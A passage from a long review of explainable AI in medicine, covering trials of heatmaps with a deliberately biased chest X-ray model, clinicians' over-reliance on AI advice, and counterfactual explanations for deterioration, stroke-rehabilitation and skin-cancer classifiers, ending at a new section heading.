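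They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot of other patients shows these values rising to about zero at 53. The plot doesn't establish that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. For one patient, the predicted risk fell with age although the plotted values rose. The card therefore takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies each one's age, reruns the model and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as two lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age.

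The cards for counterfactuals rely on a decision tree, where the provider can read the stable region from the questions that lead to a decision. A neural network has no such questions. The provider can test many nearby inputs, but an untested one might still behave differently unless something limits how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tests are needed when there is such a limit. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the provider wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. Their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting this with five runs of the model. If ten features change together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 percent.

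Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody has yet shown that applicants or doctors who read a card draw fewer wrong conclusions.

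## A trial in which heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a biased model

A doctor reading a chest X-ray with help from a neural network may also see a heatmap, a type of feature attribution that colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. If the network predicts pneumonia but the coloured regions lie outside the lungs, the doctor should notice a problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to test whether clinicians catch a bad model by looking at its heatmaps.

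Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in an online survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs can no longer work properly. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct.

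The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI to provide a baseline. For the next six, they also saw AI predictions, which came from a sound model for three patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. For the ninth patient, the clinicians saw advice from a fictional colleague instead of AI predictions.

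One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the heatmap colours the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates the patient's age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

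Baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how far it moved, in percentage points, with the range of values that the data support.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

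Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the points clinicians lost with the biased model, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians would still have lost about four points. The extra 1.5 points from heatmaps with the sound model are also uncertain, because the intervals with and without heatmaps overlap widely.

These small differences would matter if they were real. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the sound one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without heatmaps, the help and the harm cancel out when about 20 percent of patients fall in the biased group (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). With heatmaps, they cancel out at about 33 percent. The trial was too small to establish an improvement of that size.

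The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told the magazine that the team had considered the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice the problem. But a heatmap over the bones doesn't show that the model is relying on age. A clinician has to know what the colours mean, see that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia and then discount the prediction. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants did not know that patients' demographics could systematically bias an AI system.

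The participants were also young, with a median age of 34, and answered a survey instead of treating patients. Specialists who work with images all day might have read the heatmaps better.

### Wrong advice, with and without reasons

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, can be much larger than in this trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

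The reasons given for wrong advice can make it more or less persuasive. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0), and a clinician's score was the average rating of the drugs they chose. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, presented it as the output of machine-learning models and made a third of the recommendations wrong. Some recommendations came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the advice. Others came with prescribing rules that experts had compiled, or with a placebo, a sentence saying only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes.

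| Support | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong advice with placebo | 0.311 |
| Wrong advice with prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong advice with list of features | 0.262 |

The score fell significantly below the baseline only when wrong advice came with a list of features. Most of that loss may have come from the advice itself, since the interval with the list (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps with the one for wrong advice without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345). Correct advice raised the score only to 0.384, which was not a significant gain.

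Distrust didn't protect the clinicians either. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. Yet accuracy fell as familiarity rose. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, so clinicians who ignored it also missed a lot of good advice.

Clinicians may also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses. They reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

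### Neurosurgeons and the best of 16 heatmaps

Heatmaps might fail to help clinicians because researchers often use a poor method to compute them. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose the one that most faithfully reflected their model. They then asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, including trainees, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own grade, saw the model's prediction and could revise their grade, then saw the heatmap and could revise it again.

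The neurosurgeons got 82.5 percent right alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and the heatmap. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heatmap was not. The model alone scored 88 percent, so the neurosurgeons were about as accurate as the model when they had its help.

The individual decisions show more clearly that the heatmap did little to protect the neurosurgeons from the model's errors. On scans that the model got wrong, 50 of their 89 decisions were right before they saw its prediction, 42 were right after they saw it, and 43 were right once they also saw the heatmap. On scans that the model got right, they initially made 94 mistakes, of which they corrected 36 after seeing the prediction and four more after seeing the heatmap.

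Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps contained no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. How closely a heatmap matched the neurosurgeons' judgment was also an unreliable guide to whether the prediction was correct. On a scale from 0 to 10, the neurosurgeons rated this match at an average of 3.1 for one correct prediction and 4.1 for one incorrect prediction.

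### Radiologists who did better with heatmaps

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All of them saw an AI score for each image, and a random half also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images that a radiologist judged correctly, was 79.1 percent with the score alone and 83.8 percent with both, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

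Both groups found 90.4 percent of the diseased images, so the whole gain came from the healthy ones. The published averages imply that radiologists cleared about 68 percent of healthy images without heatmaps and 77 percent with them. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary scans.

The same paper describes an experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Their balanced accuracy rose from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. For both groups, the figures for how often people followed the AI show whether heatmaps helped them tell good predictions from bad ones. The last column is the first figure minus the second, which would be zero for someone who followed the AI blindly.

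| | Followed correct predictions | Followed wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, with heatmaps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, with heatmaps | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |

The factory workers became better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, whereas the radiologists mainly became more likely to follow the AI's predictions, whether they were correct or wrong. This still helped overall, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images.

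The difference is probably due to what people could check. On the circuit boards, the heatmap coloured places that deviated from a faultless product, and a worker could look there to see whether a part was missing. A coloured patch on a lung draws attention to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and the two tasks also differed in other ways.

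Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier experiment with a biased model found a smaller benefit than they did because its participants had also seen biased explanations, which may have lowered their trust in the AI. That experiment's design and 1.5-point gain match those of the Jabbour trial. They could well be right, but clinicians in a real hospital don't know in advance whether their model is sound.

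Some of the most favourable results can't be credited to the explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans once without them. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be brought under control. Their accuracy rose from 57 to 65 percent when they received a model's predictions and SHAP attributions together, so the predictions alone might have produced the gain.

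### A sound dose with a false explanation

In the biased-model trial, the AI's advice was bad and the heatmap revealed it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation of good advice. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then also seeing which features had raised or lowered that recommendation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89, though the second improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then 8.5 out of 10.

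In another test with ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, so that features were shown with other features' contributions. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, but nobody told the clinicians about the change. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially among clinicians with one to three years of experience. The test was very small, but it suggests that clinicians take explanations into account and that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful.

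Results in the wider literature are about as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found 13 studies with at least 30 clinicians each that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the AI.

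The accuracy of the advice seems to matter more than whether it comes with an explanation. Explanations that make readers agree more often, whether or not the advice is right, help when the model is usually right and hurt when it isn't. To help in both situations, an explanation has to give readers something they are able to check. Experience may help them check it, but Jackson and colleagues found mixed results on whether experts or novices gain more from AI.

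### Approximation and reassurance

Critics of post-hoc explanations expected this kind of failure. Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations can't be completely faithful to the model, and that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image a network uses, not how it uses them. Heatmaps for two networks could highlight the same shadow even if one network treats it as a sign of pneumonia and the other as a sign of health.

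Hatherley and colleagues summarise several related criticisms. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that an explanation of how a model reached its output is not a reason to accept that output as true. Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy users' wish to engage critically with a model without helping them understand it better. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

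The heatmaps in the Jabbour trial were accurate enough to expose the model, since they highlighted bones when the model was estimating age, but clinicians still followed it. Rudin's complaint about heatmaps explains this result better than unfaithfulness does. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, and clinicians had to work out for themselves how the model used it.

The evidence that explanations reassure people is uneven. In the trial, the estimated harm from the biased model was, if anything, smaller with heatmaps than without, though it should have been larger if heatmaps had falsely reassured the clinicians. In the antidepressant study, the type of explanation had no significant effect on confidence or on how useful people found the advice. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment do fit the criticism. They overruled 57.7 percent of wrong predictions without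 heatmaps but only 50.8 percent with them.

The insulin study raises a more serious worry about reassurance. Its developers constrained the explanations to agree with medical knowledge, and the overlap between the explanations' top ten features and the experts' choices rose from 58.6 to 80.6 percent. In one case, the original explanation showed a combination of blood glucose and insulin as lowering the recommended dose, which the experts considered medically wrong. The revised explanation showed the combination as raising the dose. But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the model that chose the dose. If the model really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the correction hid a mistake that a doctor would need to see.

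### Reliability without explanation

Another response is to ask for evidence that the system works instead of explanations. The philosopher Alex John London, and separately Durán and Jongsma, argue that tested reliability can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Medicine already relies on trials for many drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant. A health service can act on these results without knowing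 why the model flagged any particular mammogram.

The neurosurgeons' answers also give this view some support. Their average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw how well it had performed in tests. After they had used the AI with heatmaps on 25 scans, their average trust was 6.6.

However, a reliability test can miss a bias if it doesn't check the affected group separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are 80 or older, and 30 of those 100 have pneumonia. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone 80 or older is right about 30 of them. If it is right about 90 percent of the other 900, its overall accuracy is 84 percent, which may look acceptable. Splitting the results by age would expose the problem without requiring a clinician to interpret a heatmap, but someone has to think of doing it.

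Tests on past records can also mislead when doctors will use the model to change treatment, as *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* illustrates with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data. A randomised trial of the system in use avoids this problem because its results include the effects of the changed treatment.

Such a trial can also reveal that people ignore a reliable model. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75 percent of these cases. On past calls, the system recognised more of them, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. They rarely acted on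 the alerts properly, even though they knew how well the system had performed.

The system raised many false alarms and did not show which part of the call had triggered an alert or how certain the alert was. Amann and colleagues think this may have left dispatchers unable to judge whether to believe an alert. They did not test whether an explanation would have helped, and the heatmap studies give no assurance that it would. Still, the case shows that it is worth testing how reliably the people and the model work together, rather than testing the model alone.

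Reliability figures also cannot show whether the AI is right about a particular patient, however good the trial. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about that patient knows only how often it is right in general. The neurosurgeons were most likely to ask for an explanation in this situation.

### What the defence can claim

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations often fail but think critics have gone too far. Their main evidence that explanations improve performance is the 4.7-point gain among radiologists, which is a sound result. They attribute the gain to experts following the AI more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues draw that conclusion in their paper, but only the factory workers' results support both parts of it. The radiologists overruled wrong predictions less often. The gain therefore supports using heatmaps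 with an accurate model, but gives no reason to expect them to protect anyone from an inaccurate one.

They also argue that critics apply a double standard, since human experts' explanations are often biased and may not match how the experts reached their judgments. That is a fair reply to people who reject post-hoc explanations merely for being approximate, but it doesn't address the finding that clinicians failed to benefit from heatmaps that revealed the model's bias.

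To reduce over-reliance, they suggest making people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by requiring them to wait 30 seconds or commit to a judgment of their own. The neurosurgeons did answer first, and they changed only 44 of 759 answers after seeing the prediction, but eight of those changes were for the worse. However, Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

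A more promising suggestion is to combine an explanation of the output with information about the system, such as the data behind it, its known weaknesses and its makers' efforts to avoid bias. The clinicians in the trial could only have inferred the model's bias from the coloured bones in the heatmaps, but a warning that it overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 would have made the bias clear. Somebody would have to discover the weakness first, and Jabbour recommends careful checks for bias before a hospital starts using a model.

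Explanations may be more useful at that stage to researchers who have time to examine many cases. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large hospital database without anyone first selecting the variables. Examining how the model worked revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The pattern was real, but the predictions could go wrong if the hospital changed when it called the priest, even if the patients stayed the same.

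## Counterfactual explanations shown to clinicians

The clinicians in the biased-model trial could see which parts of an X-ray the network used, but not how it used them. A counterfactual explanation might show them how. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation by showing all three to hospital staff.

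The researchers trained a neural network on 284,302 admissions in Chicago to estimate the risk that a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Its inputs are 55 features, including vital signs and blood tests, recorded at various times since admission. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university health systems each assessed five fictional patients, whom the researchers had created by altering real records. The network rated all of these patients as high-risk.

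For each patient, the participants first read a table of measurements and ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and could revise their ranking after each one. The attribution used a typical patient as its baseline. The counterfactual gave changes that would have taken the patient out of the top 5 percent for risk. The rule, an anchor, gave conditions, such as a breathing rate above 20, that would probably keep the patient in that top 5 percent.

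After each explanation, the participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from −2 to +2. The table gives the average ratings and, in the last row, the average number of features whose rank the participants changed.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
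| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on every measure, with a statistically significant lead over the other two types each time. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, only the difference in how much they felt influenced was still significant. Their written comments showed a clearer split, with 15 of 24 comments on attributions positive and 15 of 23 on counterfactuals negative.

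These results measure clinicians' opinions of the explanations, not whether they made better decisions. The re-ranking records behavior, but it doesn't show that the new ranking was better. It also favors attributions, because they come with an order of importance that participants can copy. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no false alarms to catch. In their house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues measured trust by whether people relied on the model, partly because questionnaire answers are prone to bias and people misread the items.

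### Less oxygen, lower risk

In one of Brown and colleagues' example counterfactuals, the patient would have fallen below the threshold with a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Delivered oxygen is the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes in. It is 21 percent in ordinary air, and staff raise it when a patient's lungs can't take up enough.

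The program that produced this explanation took a random sample of 100 patients from the training data. It replaced the patient's recorded heart rate over time with another patient's, did the same for other features, and looked for the fewest replacements that would bring the network's output below the threshold. The procedure does not represent why a patient was receiving oxygen.

A high oxygen setting predicts deterioration because staff choose it for patients who are already very ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient breathing 50 percent oxygen has a blood oxygen saturation of 92 percent. If a nurse turned the supply down to 21 percent, the patient's saturation might drop to 80 percent. But the network would receive the lower setting at once, so its risk estimate might fall while the patient got worse, at least until someone entered the next saturation reading.

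The pneumonia model raised the same problem of confusing the model with the patient, but nobody can remove a patient's asthma, whereas a clinician can turn down oxygen in seconds. Clinicians might also try to bring about the other three changes through treatment, since drugs can slow the heart or raise blood pressure. Whether those drugs would help depends on why the heart is racing or the pressure is low, which the explanation doesn't cover.

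A clinician can still conclude from the example that the network would have rated the patient below the threshold if those four features had followed the substituted courses and everything else had stayed the same. Those four entries are therefore worth checking first. If a loose sensor caused the high heart rate, the clinician can correct the record and run the network again.

A clinician could also reasonably expect the risk estimate to fall if the patient recovered, breathed more slowly and needed less oxygen. But the new oxygen entry would be the same whether the patient needed less oxygen or a nurse had simply turned it down, so a falling estimate does not prove recovery. Dropping below the threshold does not make a patient safe either, because someone at the 94th percentile is still at greater risk than almost everybody else.

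### Two changes or sixty

The counterfactuals in that study changed three to five features, few enough to check at the bedside. Other methods can change far more. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) applied five methods to 60 cases from a public database of breast cancer patients. The inputs combined clinical records with features a neural network had extracted from tissue images.

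The paper's own method changed an average of 2.37 features. NICE, which finds the most similar patient with the other output and copies that patient's values into the original record one at a time until the output flips, changed 11.87. The paper's version of FACE returned a similar patient's whole record, which meant 55.68 changes, and its version of Wachter and colleagues' method changed 61.62. DiCE produced a counterfactual that worked in only a third of cases.

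A doctor can weigh two or three changes but not sixty. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the methods, though. The Wachter-style search used squared distances instead of the absolute distances that Wachter and colleagues recommended to keep changes few. The new method also ended with a clean-up step, which tried resetting each changed feature to its original value and kept the reset if the output stayed flipped. Without that step, the average number of changed features rose from 2.37 to 5.05. The comparison didn't apply the step to the other methods, although it would work on their results too.

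The model is a poor test of clinical usefulness. Isa and colleagues call its two outputs benign and malignant, but everyone in the database had invasive breast cancer, and the labels separate lower from higher risk. Cancer in a lymph node, for instance, was enough to label a patient higher-risk, and lymph node status was also an input, so a counterfactual that adds an affected lymph node would only repeat the label's definition. Other inputs recorded whether the patient had died and after how many days, which no doctor making a diagnosis could know. A counterfactual that changed only one of those inputs would still score very well for brevity. No clinicians took part, so the claim that 2.37 changes suit clinical reasoning is untested.

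### Therapists who accepted less advice

Another hope is that counterfactuals will make people think harder about whether to accept an output. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested this with seven experienced therapists and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and could change their own.

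In one condition, participants saw a chart of the three features that SHAP ranked as most important. In the other, they saw the same chart plus counterfactuals from DiCE in words. For example, with less shoulder movement and a smaller range of elbow bending, the network would have scored the patient's range of motion as limited instead of full. The researchers chose the eight assessments in each condition so that the network was wrong on five of them.

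With counterfactuals, the participants made 29 more correct decisions out of 136. Lee and Chew attribute this to lower over-reliance, but participants accepted fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. The table compares the published counts with the number of right and wrong outputs each group saw.

| | Drop in wrong outputs accepted | Drop in right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
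| Students | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The students became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, while the therapists became more sceptical by about the same amount whether the network was right or wrong. This scepticism helped the therapists overall because most of the outputs were wrong. If the network were right on 90 outputs out of 100, the same rates would lead them to reject about three more wrong outputs and 26 more right ones. Seven therapists are too few to establish these rates.

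Participants rated their trust at 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without. Brown and colleagues count an increase in trust as a benefit, but here the lower rating was closer to the network's accuracy, which was 37.5 percent on these cases. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without, and participants found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating.

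### An X-ray with the pneumonia taken out

A counterfactual explanation for an image changes pixels rather than measurements such as heart rate or elbow angle, and the smallest change that flips the output may be invisible. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to make changes that people can see. The classifier they explained sorts chest X-rays into healthy lungs and lungs with pneumonia, which appears as cloudy areas. It classified 91.7 percent of test images correctly.

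The program has two generators, which are networks that produce images. One turns X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays with pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. Training adjusts them to keep down a total penalty:

penalty = unrealistic + 10 × not reversible + needless change + verdict not flipped

The first term penalises generated X-rays more when another network can tell them from real ones. The second term compares an original X-ray with the result of passing it through both generators in turn, so it would penalise a generator that moved the heart or removed a rib. The third term penalises changes to images that already belong to the target group.

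Those three terms come from an existing method for converting one kind of image into another. Mertes and colleagues added the fourth, which penalizes the generator when the classifier's probabilities for the altered image are far from the intended result. Suppose a generator is removing pneumonia and the classifier still gives the altered image a 70 percent probability of pneumonia and 30 percent of being healthy. The penalty is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. At 5 and 95 percent, it is 0.005. An image that looks healthy to a person doesn't help explain the classifier unless the classifier's prediction changes too. With the fourth term, the prediction changed for 95 percent of the altered test images, compared with 38 percent without it.

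Aiming for near certainty makes the generators produce bigger changes than are needed to cross the decision threshold, so the result isn't the closest counterfactual. Mertes and colleagues wanted the changes to be obvious to people without medical training, and they accept that experts might find them exaggerated.

The study recruited 118 people online, eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw 12 X-rays with one kind of explanation and used a slider to fade from the original to either the altered, counterfactual image or a heatmap made with LIME or another method, LRP. They then had to predict the classifier's output. The counterfactual group did much better than either heatmap group, and was also better at describing what the classifier responds to. The heatmap groups often named organs or regions, because the heatmaps highlight much the same places in cloudy and clear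 lungs.

The prediction result is weak evidence that participants understood the classifier. A counterfactual always shows the opposite of the classifier's verdict, so if the slider makes the lungs clearer, the classifier must have detected pneumonia. A participant could get every answer right by watching whether the lungs became clearer or cloudier, without learning anything that would help with a new X-ray. The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding, because nothing on the screen revealed those answers.

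Trust was higher with counterfactuals than with LRP, but the difference from LIME was not significant (p = 0.07). Higher trust was not clearly a benefit in this study, because the researchers had picked the 12 X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on six of them.

### What five skin-cancer classifiers relied on

In the most convincing medical use of counterfactual images so far, experts used them to examine classifiers rather than to make decisions about patients. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps for the public.

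For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one the classifier would call benign and one it would call malignant. They had modified an earlier method so that training didn't reward the generators for changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which or which classifier was involved, said which looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed. They reviewed hundreds of pairs per classifier, made from 192 original images.

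The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. Four classifiers generally rated darker lesions as higher risk. The fifth did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), a type of image it had never trained on.

Other differences had no obvious medical justification. Hair on the surrounding skin tended to shift the classifiers' outputs for close-up images towards benign. A pinker image shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin shifted outputs towards malignant, most often in a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. The audit couldn't show whether skin tone or lighting was responsible, but either could lead to worse results for people with dark skin.

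A heatmap would probably not have shown most of this. It can highlight a lesion but can't show that the lesion's darkness matters, and it can't isolate a pink tint that covers the entire picture.

DeGrave and colleagues used real images to confirm one finding from the generated images, the effect of colour. They shifted the colour of 20,260 real images by a fixed formula and reran the classifiers, and the outputs moved in the directions that the dermatologists' notes had suggested. They had no reliable way to do the same for hair or skin texture.

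The method can find only features that a generator can produce and a dermatologist can name. How often the experts noticed a difference also doesn't measure its importance, because a faint change can move the output a lot. And the team examined only original images for which all the classifiers' altered versions looked clean and flipped the output, which may have excluded some kinds of image.

Auditors have started using similar methods elsewhere. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* covers classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including some that can, surprisingly, predict a patient's race. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* ran altered tissue images through three other classifiers, and their outputs shifted in the intended direction, which suggests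 the alterations capture something real about the tissue. Disagreement between classifiers can be more informative for an audit, though. The pink tint pushed two classifiers in opposite directions, so at least one had learned something unrelated to cancer.

### A review that favours counterfactuals

Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main explanation for clinicians, but a review published six weeks earlier found the most consistent benefits in 11 studies of example-based explanations, which include counterfactuals and similar past cases. Most of the 51 studies examined in that review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), tested attributions, mainly heatmaps. Clinicians tended to like attributions, but in the better studies these rarely improved their diagnoses.

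Both findings could be true. For a table of vital signs, an attribution shows that heart rate mattered and whether it raised or lowered the model's output. A heatmap doesn't show the direction of an effect, but an altered image shows which change in the image moves the output which way.

But the evidence for example-based explanations is weak. The review's strongest support is the *GANterfactual* study, which it rates as having a low risk of bias. The review counts all 118 of the study's participants among its 861 "clinicians", although it acknowledges elsewhere that nearly all of the 118 were laypeople. It also wrongly reports that counterfactuals beat both kinds of heatmap on trust, and it cites the study as evidence of what clinicians prefer, although each participant saw only one kind of explanation.

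Two other favourable studies had 16 and 10 participants. One showed clinicians similar cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both methods may work by making people compare alternatives, but that doesn't show that an altered X-ray would do the same.

Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60 percent of the studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten evaluators. Only six studies explicitly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs, and two of those found that the explanations did.

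### Which clinical tasks they suit

The case for counterfactual explanations is strongest in auditing. An auditor can look at many counterfactuals, form a suspicion and test it by running the model on real images, and no patient's treatment depends on reading one example correctly. The obstacles are practical. Training one generator for the skin-cancer audit took between a week and a month, and the developers of several other classifiers declined to share their models. A hospital that wants such an audit may have to secure access to the model before it buys the system.

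A counterfactual is useful for pointing out things to check in a single output. It can lead a clinician to a mistyped oxygen setting or show that a skin lesion's rating depends on the lighting. There is no good evidence yet that it helps clinicians decide when to overrule a model, and the therapists' results are a reason for caution. It probably works best alongside an attribution. Of the 39 clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study, 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Fifteen of those 18 included counterfactuals, and the same number included attributions.

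Counterfactuals of this kind are not adequate for choosing a treatment, which requires a trial or a sound causal model. Removing the features that staff can't change, as a lender might remove those a loan applicant can't change, would make the problem worse, because delivered oxygen would stay on the list.

Counterfactual explanations can inform patients and their families, but may also mislead them. An altered X-ray can show a layperson what a classifier treats as a sign of pneumonia, and participants in the *GANterfactual* study seem to have understood this. But the X-rays were of strangers, so participants had no reason to mistake the clear version for a forecast of their own recovery. With the deterioration model, a relative who heard that the patient's risk would be lower on less oxygen might reasonably ask the nurse to turn it down.

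## A refused phone contract at the EU Court of Justice

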